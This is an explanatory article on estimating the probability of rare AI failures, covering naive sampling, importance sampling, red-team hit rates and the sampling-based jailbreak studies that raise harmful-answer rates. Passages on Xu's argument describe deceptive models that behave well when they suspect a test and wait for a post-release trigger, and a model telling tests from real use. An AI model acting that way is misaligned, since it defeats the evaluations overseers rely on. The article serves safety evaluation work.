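# Finding rare AI failures by shifting the test distribution, and estimating how likely they are

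## Why ordinary testing misses rare failures

Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics for outcomes too infrequent to count directly, such as the failure of a bridge in an earthquake. In recent years researchers have applied it to AI systems, mainly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A well-trained model handles nearly every request acceptably, but on a very few it may give instructions for making a weapon or delete files it wasn't asked to touch. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know how often such failures happen. To estimate this, researchers sample from a distribution chosen to make failures common, then adjust the result to account for that choice.

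Before release, developers test their models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a scoring rule, and with red-teaming, in which people or other programs act as attackers and look for prompts that make the model misbehave. These methods work well for failures that happen one time in a hundred but mostly miss those that happen one time in a million, largely because they try too few prompts.

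### The quantity to estimate

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the problem a compact form. An input x comes from some distribution of inputs, here called the original distribution. A model M turns x into an output M(x). A failure detector C looks at the output and returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The wanted number is the failure probability,

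μ = P(C(M(x)) = 1).

Using μ leaves p free to denote the original distribution. The detector can be an exact rule (such as whether the output contains a given word), a trained classifier, or another language model acting as judge. The choice of detector determines what μ measures, so a stricter judge gives a larger μ for the same model.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands. Each layer of the network turns the tokens so far into long lists of numbers, called activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary, a raw score that is higher for tokens more likely to come next. The software converts the logits into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. A gradient is the list of rates at which some number, such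 as a logit, would change with a small change to each input or each of the model's internal weights. Search methods use gradients to decide which direction to search in.

### Unusual inputs and unusual outputs

A failure can be rare because the inputs that trigger it are rare. Wu and Hilton isolate this case by setting the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to zero. The model then always picks the token with the highest logit, so a given prompt always gets the same answer and all the randomness comes from the input x. In one of their input distributions, each prompt is "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation, and they ask how often the model's next token is one particular, very unlikely token.

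A failure can also be rare for a single prompt, because at temperatures above zero the model samples each token at random, so one prompt can lead to an enormous number of different answers. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, hold the input fixed and estimate the probability of failure across all the answers the model might write. They are concerned about agents, which are models that act on their own by running code and calling other software, because a single failure could wipe a production database.

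In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much testers miss when they follow the usual practice of asking once. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without any jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's training). When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request at temperature zero, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, 74.0% got at least one. The same change raised the figure from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. A judge model scored the answers, and over 10,000 answers even a very small rate of false alarms would inflate these figures. But for about 257 of the requests, the judge flagged none of Olmo's 10,000 answers, which suggests that false alarms were uncommon, at least on that model's refusals.

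Lowering the temperature does not eliminate failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that failure rates rose with temperature but were still about 5.5% at temperature zero.

In deployment both kinds of chance operate at once, and μ is the average, over inputs, of each input's chance of producing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call that chance the query's elicitation probability. A μ of one in a million could mean that one prompt in a million always fails, or that every prompt fails one time in a million. In the first case, a tester who samples a single harmless prompt ten thousand times is wasting effort and should try new prompts instead. In the second, new prompts are no better than repeats.

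Published results do not always distinguish how many prompts can produce a failure from how often failures occur. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers can tell how many prompts produced at least one harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

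### What counting costs

The obvious way to estimate μ is to draw N cases from the original distribution, count the failures, and divide by N. This is naive sampling, which statisticians call naive or vanilla Monte Carlo. The estimate is right on average, and Beck and Zuev (2015) stress in *Rare Event Simulation* that its accuracy does not depend on how many dimensions the input has or how irregular the region of failures is. Its accuracy depends only on N and μ, and when μ is small, an accurate estimate requires a very large N.

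Each draw contributes 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, so it has variance μ(1 − μ). The average of N independent draws has variance μ(1 − μ)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by μ gives the standard error as a fraction of the thing being measured:

relative standard error = √((1 − μ)/(μN)) ≈ 1/√(μN).

The tester expects to see μN failures, and the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on that number. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At μ = 10⁻⁹, one failure turns up per billion draws on average, so seeing 100 takes about 10¹¹ draws. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, the entire service would take about forty days to produce 10¹¹ answers, and the tester would have to grade every one to estimate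 the rate of a single kind of failure.

Published sample sizes for the same μ differ mainly because researchers want different levels of precision. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) give 10⁷ samples for μ = 10⁻⁵, which again meets the 10% standard. Liu and colleagues give 10⁶ for the same probability, which yields about ten failures and an error of roughly 32%.

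*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) explains that an estimate of a tiny probability is meaningful only if its error is small compared with the probability itself. An estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion event is off by only one billionth, but that error is 100% of the true probability. When μ is far below 1/N, naive sampling nearly always returns zero, and, as Wu and Hilton observe, a zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

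Their own experiment shows how soon brute-force sampling becomes imprecise. To get reference probabilities for checking their methods, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each of their test models, which have one to four layers and are tiny by current standards. With that many inputs, an output with probability 10⁻⁹ is expected to appear only about four times, so the estimate of its probability has a relative error of nearly 50%.

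### What a clean test establishes

Even when a test finds no failures, the tester can calculate an upper bound on the failure probability μ. The chance of N clean results in a row is (1 − μ)^N, and the 95% upper bound is the largest μ for which this chance is at least 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this bound for small drug trials as 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N for large N. They also warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no harm was observed in a small trial.

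Kaur applies the same bound to AI. A model that gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, could still have a true failure rate of up to 0.57%, or one in 174. With zero in 2,100, the size of the largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review, the rate could still be up to 0.14%. The table gives Kaur's figures for how often a model with a known failure rate would pass with no failures.

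| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

The top row supports using benchmarks, since a model that fails one time in a hundred will almost never get through AdvBench without failing. Kaur is therefore right to object to the view that such tests are close to worthless. In the lower rows, where failures are rarer, we should expect the model to pass whether or not it is safe.

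These percentages assume independent prompts, but real benchmarks contain groups of paraphrases built from a few templates. If each template has 25 prompts and results within a template correlate at just 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

Putting an upper bound on a very small failure rate also takes many runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. That is fewer than the 10¹¹ needed to measure such a probability, but the test often rejects programs that meet the target. A program whose true rate is exactly 10⁻⁹ would pass only 5% of the time, and one with a rate ten times lower would still fail the test about a quarter of the time.

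### Small probabilities at deployment scale

None of this would matter much if a one-in-a-million failure could be ignored. For a system with few users perhaps it can. Over n independent queries, though, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − μ)^n.

If a model fails with probability μ = 10⁻⁶ per query and receives a million queries a day, it fails once a day on average. The chance of at least one failure is about 63% on any given day and 99.9% over a week. At ChatGPT's reported volume, the same μ gives some 2,500 failures a day. Even a one-in-a-billion failure, which takes 10¹¹ samples to measure, would occur at that volume on about nine days out of ten.

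Kim and colleagues point out that over a million queries, a model with 99.9% accuracy fails 1,000 times, while one with 99.999% accuracy fails 10 times. Both models would look nearly perfect on a benchmark of a few hundred questions.

Some queries are more likely than others to cause a failure, so Jones and colleagues give each query i its own elicitation probability pᵢ. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), and the few queries with the largest pᵢ often account for much of it. An evaluation set typically holds hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day in deployment, so the set probably doesn't include the worst queries users will send. Both formulas also assume that each query is a fresh draw from the same distribution, which is no longer true when a user finds a prompt that causes a failure and pastes it a thousand times.

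A test can also mislead when the sample is large enough. Inputs can change after testing, and Wu and Hilton note that a deliberate change, such as the spread of a jailbreak, can make a formerly rare input common. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, labelled at least 98.9% of runs from each type of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

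Williams and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by replaying real users' conversations, with personal details removed, and letting the new model write the next reply. This is about as close to the original distribution as a developer can get before release, but it is still naive sampling. They note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance is a little under 10%. For such failures, they suggest skewing the sample to make misbehaviour more likely and then correcting for the bias, which is done with importance weights.

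## What searching finds and what estimating adds

To make failures more common in a sample, a tester has to know something about what causes them. Red teams search for these causes and usually produce a list of failing prompts. The list shows that the model can fail, but not how often it fails.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate three jobs for people who test cars, aircraft and other machines run by software. Falsification means finding any one case in which the system fails. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failing case with the highest probability under the original distribution. Failure probability estimation means computing the total probability of all the failing cases. For a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, that total is

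μ = Σ p(x) · C(M(x)),

where the sum runs over every possible input x. Falsification needs a single nonzero term, while estimation needs the whole sum.

One failing input x proves that μ is at least p(x). For text, this bound is almost useless because any particular long prompt is extremely improbable. If each token in a 50-token prompt had a one in ten chance of following the tokens before it, the whole prompt would have probability 10⁻⁵⁰. μ also depends on how many other prompts fail and how common they are, which we can't learn from one example.

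Red-teaming often shows that a failure is possible without trying to measure its rate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls an "existence proof". Such a proof is much more useful when nobody knew the failure was possible than when everyone knows the system can fail. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) notes that showing some failure exists is trivial for a car driving in a city. Engineers need to know how often the car fails and which kinds of failure are most likely.

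Sinha and colleagues compared two simulated rockets that had to land within 15 metres of the centre of a pad in gusty wind, with an acceptable failure rate of one in 100,000. Both designs sometimes missed the pad, so a search for failures would have given the same result for each. In 50 million simulated landings, the failure probability was 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ for one rocket and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the other. Naive sampling with at most 100,000 runs was enough to reject the worse rocket, but it would produce only about two failures for the better one, too few to tell whether that design met the standard. With the same number of runs, their own method, which searches for failures and corrects for the search, showed that neither rocket met the standard.

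### Equal hit rates, unequal failure probabilities

Suppose two coding agents, A and B, sometimes delete files the user told them to keep. Agent A does it whenever a request mixes two languages in a certain way, which happens in one ordinary request in a million. Agent B does it whenever a file name contains a certain odd string of punctuation, which happens in one ordinary request in a billion. Neither agent does it otherwise. A red team has discovered both triggers and uses each in half of its attempts, so its hit rate is 50% against either agent. But in ordinary use, A fails a thousand times as often as B.

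The red team could recover the difference if it knew how common each trick is in ordinary requests. The failure probability equals the hit rate times the average importance weight (p/q) of the hits. Agent A's failing requests make up 10⁻⁶ of ordinary traffic and half of the red team's, so their average weight is 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying by the hit rate of 0.5 gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. For agent B, the average weight is 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the failure probability is 10⁻⁹.

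A red team's hit rate is the probability that an attempt by that particular team succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the attack success rate, the hit rate that jailbreak researchers usually publish, as an estimate of a quantity that depends on the distribution of harmful requests, the criterion for success and the conditions under which the attacker works. Two success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities.

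Attack success rates often aren't comparable, because they usually count the harmful requests that the attacker got answered, however many attempts each one took. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack collected 392 answers per request and succeeded if the most promising one was harmful, while the older attack collected only one answer. With 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once.

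They then sampled repeatedly from Llama 2 chat models, using 100 harmful prompts and 49 settings for the randomness of the output. The share of single answers that were harmful stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. However, the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in 49 tries rose as the output became more random. More randomness made many prompts less likely to produce a harmful answer, but it raised the chance for others from practically zero to a small one, which made failures much easier to find through repeated sampling.

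### When the search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search doesn't show that μ is zero. The failures may lie where nobody looked, or they may be too rare to find with the effort spent. Naive sampling doesn't help, because its samples contain no failures either. Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling will probably also give an estimate of zero if failing inputs are hard to find.

Software testers met this problem earlier with fuzzing, in which one program feeds many generated inputs to another and checks for crashes. *STADS* (2018) applies a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. The tester sorts inputs into "species", for instance by the path each one takes through the code, and counts the species seen exactly once. Dividing that count by the number of inputs gives the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input belongs to a new species.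 If ten million inputs have produced five species seen only once, the chance is about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no error has appeared so far, this figure is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, because an unseen error would itself be a new species. The bound applies only to inputs from the fuzzer, and ordinary users may send very different ones.

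Mark Xu poses a similar question about AI in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024). Xu imagines an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. A red team tries many project descriptions and gets no such suggestion. Xu proposes to treat the red team as a process D that produces inputs, and to estimate

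P(C(M(x)) = 1) for x drawn from D,

the chance that an input from this process leads to a catastrophe. Any repeatable procedure with some randomness in it defines such a distribution, for example one in which another AI rewrites training prompts. The chance can be above zero even if the red team has never succeeded.

Suppose the probability of failure is one in a million per attempt. A red team that makes 10,000 attempts has a 1% chance of finding a failure, so it will most likely report none. Attackers who repeat the same process ten million times will almost certainly find one. A developer could foresee this from an estimate of the failure probability, but not from the red team's report alone.

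Xu is also concerned about deceptive models, which would behave well whenever they suspected a test. Such a model would probably misjudge its situation occasionally. Xu argues that catastrophic actions are too complex to happen by accident, so even very rare misjudgments would give a deceptive model a much higher failure probability than a harmless one. A rough estimate would then be enough to tell the two apart.

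The argument depends on a detector that catches at least some catastrophes, and on a red team that can produce the inputs that cause them. Xu admits that the second condition can fail. A deceptive model might wait for a particular input it expects to see after release, one the red team can't construct. The probability under D could then be zero even though the model is dangerous.

Even a perfect answer to Xu's question would only give a hit rate too low to observe in direct trials. Converting that rate into the probability of failure in ordinary use would still require importance weights. At the time, the Alignment Research Center's attempts to estimate such probabilities without finding failing inputs had not yet beaten importance sampling.

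### One failure or every important kind

One failure is enough to prove that a system can fail, so a search with that aim can stop at the first one it finds. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods, which search for failures, tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, without exploring the others.

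If the search misses one kind of failure, the estimate can be far too low. Say a model has two kinds of failure, with probabilities of 9 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁷ in ordinary use, and the search finds only the rarer kind because it is easier to reach. The tester builds a shifted distribution around that kind, and 95% of its samples are failures. The estimate comes out near 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the true total. Drawing more samples from the same distribution will mostly make the tester more confident in the wrong estimate.

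Yang and colleagues ran into this difficulty with a very simple "failure", a chosen token appearing anywhere in the model's output. The token can appear at any position and after many different beginnings, so we can't learn much about the total probability from one output that contains it. To see a one-in-a-billion event reliably in 512 samples, they had to make it over a million times more likely and spread the increase across the many ways it could happen.

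Yang and colleagues distinguish two mistakes that a search signal, the score used to steer toward failures, can make. If it also gives high scores to harmless outputs, the tester wastes some samples, which the failure detector then marks as 0. If it gives low scores to some failures, those failures may be missing from the estimate or appear only rarely, with a very large weight. They therefore accept wasted samples to avoid missing failures. A red team in a hurry would sensibly do the reverse, since it only needs to find one kind of failure quickly.

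The number of distinct kinds of failure also doesn't show how likely failure is. Sinha and colleagues compared two car-racing agents with almost the same average score, 903 and 899. The agent with two kinds of failure had a failure probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, while the agent with one kind had a probability of about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶. In the rocket comparison, by contrast, the design that failed ten times as often had the more concentrated failures.

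A good estimate makes a separate search unnecessary. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes that estimating the failure probability does all three jobs in Corso and colleagues' survey, because the tester finds failing cases along the way and can easily pick out the most probable.

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling method if the tester can compute the weights, which requires knowing the probability of each input under both the original and the shifted distribution. A program that picks tokens at random can record the probabilities it used. A human red-teamer can't know how likely they were to write a given prompt, so their discoveries can help a tester choose a shifted distribution but can't go directly into the weighted average.

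### Dividing a budget between prompts and answers

When the model's answers are random, a searcher can use computation to improve the prompt or to sample more answers to the current one. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured this trade-off for five published attack methods and four models of at most 8 billion parameters. One step of prompt improvement took as much computation as sampling 35 to 392 extra answers, depending on the method. Yet the usual practice was to use nearly all the computation on improving the prompt and sample one answer at the end.

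Taking 100 to 200 samples and far fewer improvement steps matched the harm achieved by that practice with the least computation, up to 100 times less. For more harmful results, the best number of samples was close to 500, the largest number tested.

More sampling also changed which model looked safer. Under one of the attacks, Gemma 3 1B seemed more robust than Llama 3.1 8B with one answer per prompt, but less robust with 50. Angell and colleagues saw a similar reversal without any attack. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B until they had sampled about 1,000 answers per request, and to more requests after that.

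Beyer and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of its answers is harmful, so their figures are a guide to searching for failures. Someone estimating a probability would divide the budget differently. Even if 150 answers to one prompt are all harmless, the 95% upper bound on that prompt's failure rate is about 2%. A precise rate for a prompt that an attacker has optimised also helps very little in estimating how often ordinary users would see failures, since they would almost never type it.

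### The combined loop

A tester who wants both the failures and their probability can combine the two activities in a loop:

1. Search for failures by any method that works.
2. Shift the sampling distribution toward the failures found, while leaving some probability for others.
3. Sample from the shifted distribution and run the failure detector on the results.
4. Reweight the failures and average over all the samples to estimate μ.
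5. Check for failures that the shifted distribution misses.
6. Repeat, using whatever the check turned up.

Checking the estimate is the hardest step. Corso and colleagues describe one warning sign, an effective sample size (the number of equally weighted samples that would give an equally precise estimate) far below the actual number of samples. This means a few samples with very large weights dominate the estimate. But Yang and colleagues stress that the observed weights can't rule out failures that no sample reached. The effective sample size can be high even when the samples miss a whole kind of failure.

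The tester therefore needs failures from another source, such as a second search by a different method. For each one, they can compute the ratio of its original probability to its shifted probability. If the ratio is much larger than for the failures already in the sample, the shifted distribution produces that kind of failure too rarely and needs to change. Corso and colleagues also mention a proposal to combine the importance-sampling estimate with a naive one, which limits how much a badly chosen shift can distort the result. This helps little for a one-in-a-billion failure, because the naive sample will almost certainly contain no failures.

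Yang and colleagues automate much of the loop. In each round they sample from an altered copy of the model, compute the weights, and adjust the copy to make failures more likely. If the weights become too uneven, they hold the copy closer to the original model. They monitor the weights of all the samples until a tenth of a batch are failures, then monitor only the weights of the failures. When training ends they draw fresh samples for the final estimate, so that failures that turned up by luck in the training batches don't count toward the result.

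## Turning a shifted sample back into a probability

Statisticians call the reweighting step of this loop importance sampling. If an outcome is twice as likely under the shifted distribution as under the original one, each occurrence counts half. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, traces the method's use for small probabilities to the study of nuclear shielding around 1950. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, notes that the method can turn an intractable problem into an easy one but can also give infinite variance. It can also produce an estimate that looks precise but is ten times too low.

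### Why the weights work

Let z be whatever the tester draws at random, which may be a prompt, an answer or both. Let F(z) be 1 if the failure detector marks z as a failure and 0 otherwise. Under the original distribution p, the failure probability is

μ = Σ p(z) F(z).

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(z), its probability under the shifted distribution, leaves the sum unchanged:

μ = Σ q(z) · [p(z)/q(z)] · F(z) = E_q[w(z) F(z)], where w(z) = p(z)/q(z).

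E_q means the average over draws from q, so the tester can estimate μ by drawing N outcomes from q and computing

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(zᵢ) F(zᵢ).

Each failure adds its importance weight to the sum, and each harmless outcome adds nothing.

The division only makes sense where q(z) is above zero. Angell and colleagues require this for every output the original model could produce, but this estimate only requires that q can produce every failure that p can, which is called the support condition. If q can't produce some of the failures, the estimate converges to the probability of the others, so it is too low no matter how many samples the tester draws. This can happen by accident if the tester's sampler drops the least likely tokens before picking one, as many text generators do, and the deployed model doesn't.

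When the support condition holds, the estimate is unbiased. Each term in the sum has mean μ whatever q is, so if many testers repeated the whole procedure, their estimates would average out to μ. But a tester usually runs the procedure only once, and unbiasedness doesn't guarantee that a single estimate is close to μ.

For a language model's answer y, the tester can compute the weight exactly. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so

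w(y) = ∏ p(next token | earlier tokens) / q(next token | earlier tokens).

The tester passes the finished answer through both models and multiplies the ratios of their token probabilities. Small differences accumulate quickly. If p gives each token 1.1 times the probability that q gives it, the weight is about 117 after 50 tokens and 5 × 10²⁰ after 500. Yang and colleagues point out that a long fixed prompt doesn't have this effect, since only the generated tokens add factors to the product.

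Some versions of importance sampling divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N. Analysts need this when they know p only up to a constant factor, which is common in Bayesian statistics. Hesterberg advises against it for small probabilities. In one test, he estimated the 1% chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326, using 40 draws from a normal distribution centred on that value. Dividing by the sum of the weights made the mean squared error about 60 times larger, which was also larger than the error from naive sampling. The sum depends heavily on the few draws far below 2.326, which have large weights but reveal little about the tail probability.

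### The ideal shifted distribution

If the tester could choose any q at all, the best choice would be

q*(z) = p(z) F(z) / μ,

which is the original distribution conditioned on failure. Every draw from q* is a failure, and every draw has the weight p(z)/q*(z) = μ. A single sample would give the exact answer, with zero variance.

Nobody can use this distribution, q*, because its formula contains μ, the number the tester is trying to find. Sampling from q* is no easier. The tester would have to multiply the language model's probability for each candidate token by the chance that an answer continuing with that token ends in failure. As Yang and colleagues explain, computing that chance means summing over every possible continuation. GPT-2 Small, an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers. Before the first token, the chance of eventual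 failure is μ itself, so the tester would need to know μ to sample even that token.

The ideal q is still a useful target. It makes every failure more likely by the same factor, 1/μ, so the different kinds of failure keep their original proportions. A practical q has good coverage if it nearly does the same. It under-covers a kind of failure if that kind makes up a much smaller share of the failures under q than under p, and those failures then have unusually large weights.

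### Two sources of error

A practical q can fall short of q* by producing too few failures or by producing them in the wrong proportions. Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate accordingly. Let r be the hit rate, and let q_F be the shifted distribution conditioned on failure. Then

Var(μ̂) = (μ²/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r], where χ² = Σ q*(z)²/q_F(z) − 1,

and the sum runs over all failures.

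To see where the formula comes from, note that a single term w(z)F(z) has variance E_q[w²F] − μ². For any failure, p(z) = μq*(z) and q(z) = r·q_F(z), so its weight is μq*(z)/(r·q_F(z)). Squaring the weight and averaging over q gives

E_q[w²F] = (μ²/r) Σ q*(z)²/q_F(z) = (μ²/r)(1 + χ²).

Subtracting μ² and dividing by N gives the result.

The first term in the brackets measures scarcity and depends only on the hit rate. The second measures mismatch through χ², the chi-square divergence of q* from q_F, which is zero when the shifted distribution keeps the failures in their original proportions. χ² grows very large when an important kind of failure has a very small share under q, because the formula squares that kind's true share and divides by its share under q.

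Naive sampling is the special case q = p, where the hit rate is μ, the mismatch is zero, and the formula reduces to μ(1 − μ)/N. For μ = 10⁻⁶, the scarcity term is about a million. Raising the hit rate to 10% lowers the term to 9, which gives a relative error of 9.5% with 1,000 samples if there is no mismatch. Raising the hit rate to 50% lowers the term to 1. Further increases gain little, and continuing to push q toward the failures already found risks a much larger mismatch.

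### A precise answer that is ten times too low

In the earlier example, the tester's search found only the rarer of a model's two kinds of failure. That kind, A, has probability 10⁻⁷, and the other, B, has probability 9 × 10⁻⁷, so μ is 10⁻⁶. We assume that the shifted distribution has q(A) = 0.5 and q(B) = 10⁻⁵ and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that all failures of the same kind have the same weight.

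The weight of an A is 10⁻⁷/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the weight of a B is 9 × 10⁻⁷/10⁻⁵ = 0.09. In 1,000 samples the tester gets about 500 As, which together contribute 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁷/1,000 = 10⁻⁷ to the estimate. The chance of getting no B is (1 − 10⁻⁵)^1,000, or about 99%, and in those runs the estimate is about 10⁻⁷, ten times too low. In nearly all the others, a single B adds 0.09/1,000 = 9 × 10⁻⁵, which makes the estimate about ninety times too high. The estimate is unbiased, so its average over all runs is 10⁻⁶, but no single run gives a value close to that.

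Now suppose the tester knows about both kinds of failure and uses q(A) = 0.05 and q(B) = 0.45. Every failure has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶, so there is no mismatch, and 1,000 samples give a relative error of about 3%. Naive sampling would need a billion samples to do as well. Both shifted distributions have a hit rate of about one half, so the tester can't choose between them by counting failures.

The table applies the variance formula to these two shifts, to naive sampling, and to two shifts in between.

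| Sampling distribution | q(A) | q(B) | Scarcity term | Mismatch term | Relative error, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (naive sampling) | 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,000,000 | 0 | 3,162% |
| Nearly all on A | 0.5 | 0.00001 | 1 | 81,000 | 900% |
| Mostly on A | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1 | 14.2 | 12% |
| Even split | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.3 | 5% |
| True proportions | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 3% |

In the middle rows, a shift that produces nine As for every B, the reverse of the true proportions, still gives an error of only 12%. An even split, which the tester can choose without knowing which failure is more common, gives 5%. The tester needs to know that B exists and how to produce it, but can be quite wrong about its frequency.

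Judged only by variance, putting nearly all the samples on A is about twelve times better than naive sampling. But naive sampling returns zero in 99.9% of runs, and a tester who gets zero at least knows that the sample may have been too small, whereas an estimate of 10⁻⁷ based on 500 observed failures looks reliable.

The two bracketed terms add up to the chi-square divergence of the ideal distribution q* from q, and the tester can also use this sum to gauge how many samples are needed. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives necessary and sufficient sample sizes in terms of the divergence between the distribution of interest and the one sampled. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) constructs cases in which a smaller sample produces a significant error with high probability. For the shift with nearly all its weight on A, the sum is about 81,000. A sample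 of that size would contain 0.8 Bs on average, so B begins to appear at roughly this size. The relative error would still be about 100%, and reducing it to 10% would take about eight million samples.

*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem for a system whose inputs follow a normal distribution and which fails in two separate regions. Suppose x is a standard normal variable and the system fails when x is above 5 or below −5. A tester who knows only the upper region might sample from a normal distribution centred on 5. About half the samples are failures, and the estimate is half the true value. A sample at −5 would have a weight of about 2 × 10¹⁶, but the chance of drawing one that low is less than 10⁻²³. The estimate's true variance is vastly greater than that of naive sampling, but no run of practical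 length would reveal it.

Bai and colleagues avoid the problem by finding every region before they sample. An optimisation program finds the most probable failing input, excludes the part of the input space that this point accounts for, and repeats the search until no failing input is left. They then sample from an equal mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each point found. They prove that, for networks whose outputs are piecewise linear functions of the input, the relative error grows slowly as the failure becomes rarer. The proof requires the optimiser to establish that no failing inputs remain, a guarantee that a red team working on a chatbot does not have.

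### Why the sample may not reveal the problem

In the 99% of runs without a B, the tester has 500 failures with identical weights. The standard error calculated from the sample is about 3% of the estimate, the same as for the shift with the true proportions, but the correct value is almost 300 of these standard errors away. Repeating the experiment doesn't help much, because five runs would all miss B about 95% of the time and agree closely with one another.

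Testers commonly keep sampling until the estimated variance falls below some tolerance. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that, with high probability, they will stop at or before a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, whatever the original distribution, the shifted one or the quantity they are estimating. Testers therefore can't use this rule to distinguish an easy problem from a hopeless one.

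Testers also look at the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals n when n samples have equal weights, and it is close to 1 when one weight is far larger than all the others combined. The sums in its formula can run over every sample or only over the failures, and the two versions measure different things.

If a run contains no B, the effective sample size of its failures is 500 out of 500, the maximum. Yang and colleagues show that with an unlimited sample, the ratio of effective to actual failures would settle at 1/(1 + χ²), which here is about 1 in 40,500. The first B to appear has a weight 450,000 times that of an A, and reduces the effective sample size from 500 to about 1. A low effective sample size is therefore good evidence of a problem, but it may be high only because the sample contains no B yet.

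When a tester sees such a drop, discarding the heavy sample as an outlier would be a serious mistake, because that sample is the only sign of a kind of failure that makes up 90% of μ. A better response is to change the shifted distribution so that it produces more failures like this one, and then draw a fresh sample.

The effective sample size calculated from every sample is even less informative here. If q keeps the harmless outcomes in their original proportions, each has a weight of about 2, because they make up nearly all of p but only half of q. The effective sample size is then about 500 out of 1,000, both for the shift that misses B and for the one with the true proportions. Drawing a B barely changes it, since a weight of 0.09 is small next to 2. For the same reason, it doesn't help to check that the weights average 1, as they should. Both checks measure how well the sample represents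 the model's ordinary behaviour, which is mostly harmless outcomes.

Estimating χ² directly from the sample also fails. The largest contributions to χ² come from failures that q rarely produces, so the estimate is least reliable when coverage is worst, as Yang and colleagues point out. *The sample size required in importance sampling* reaches a similar conclusion about any diagnostic that is itself estimated by importance sampling. That is why it is useful to check the shifted distribution against failures from a second, different search.

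### Defensive mixtures

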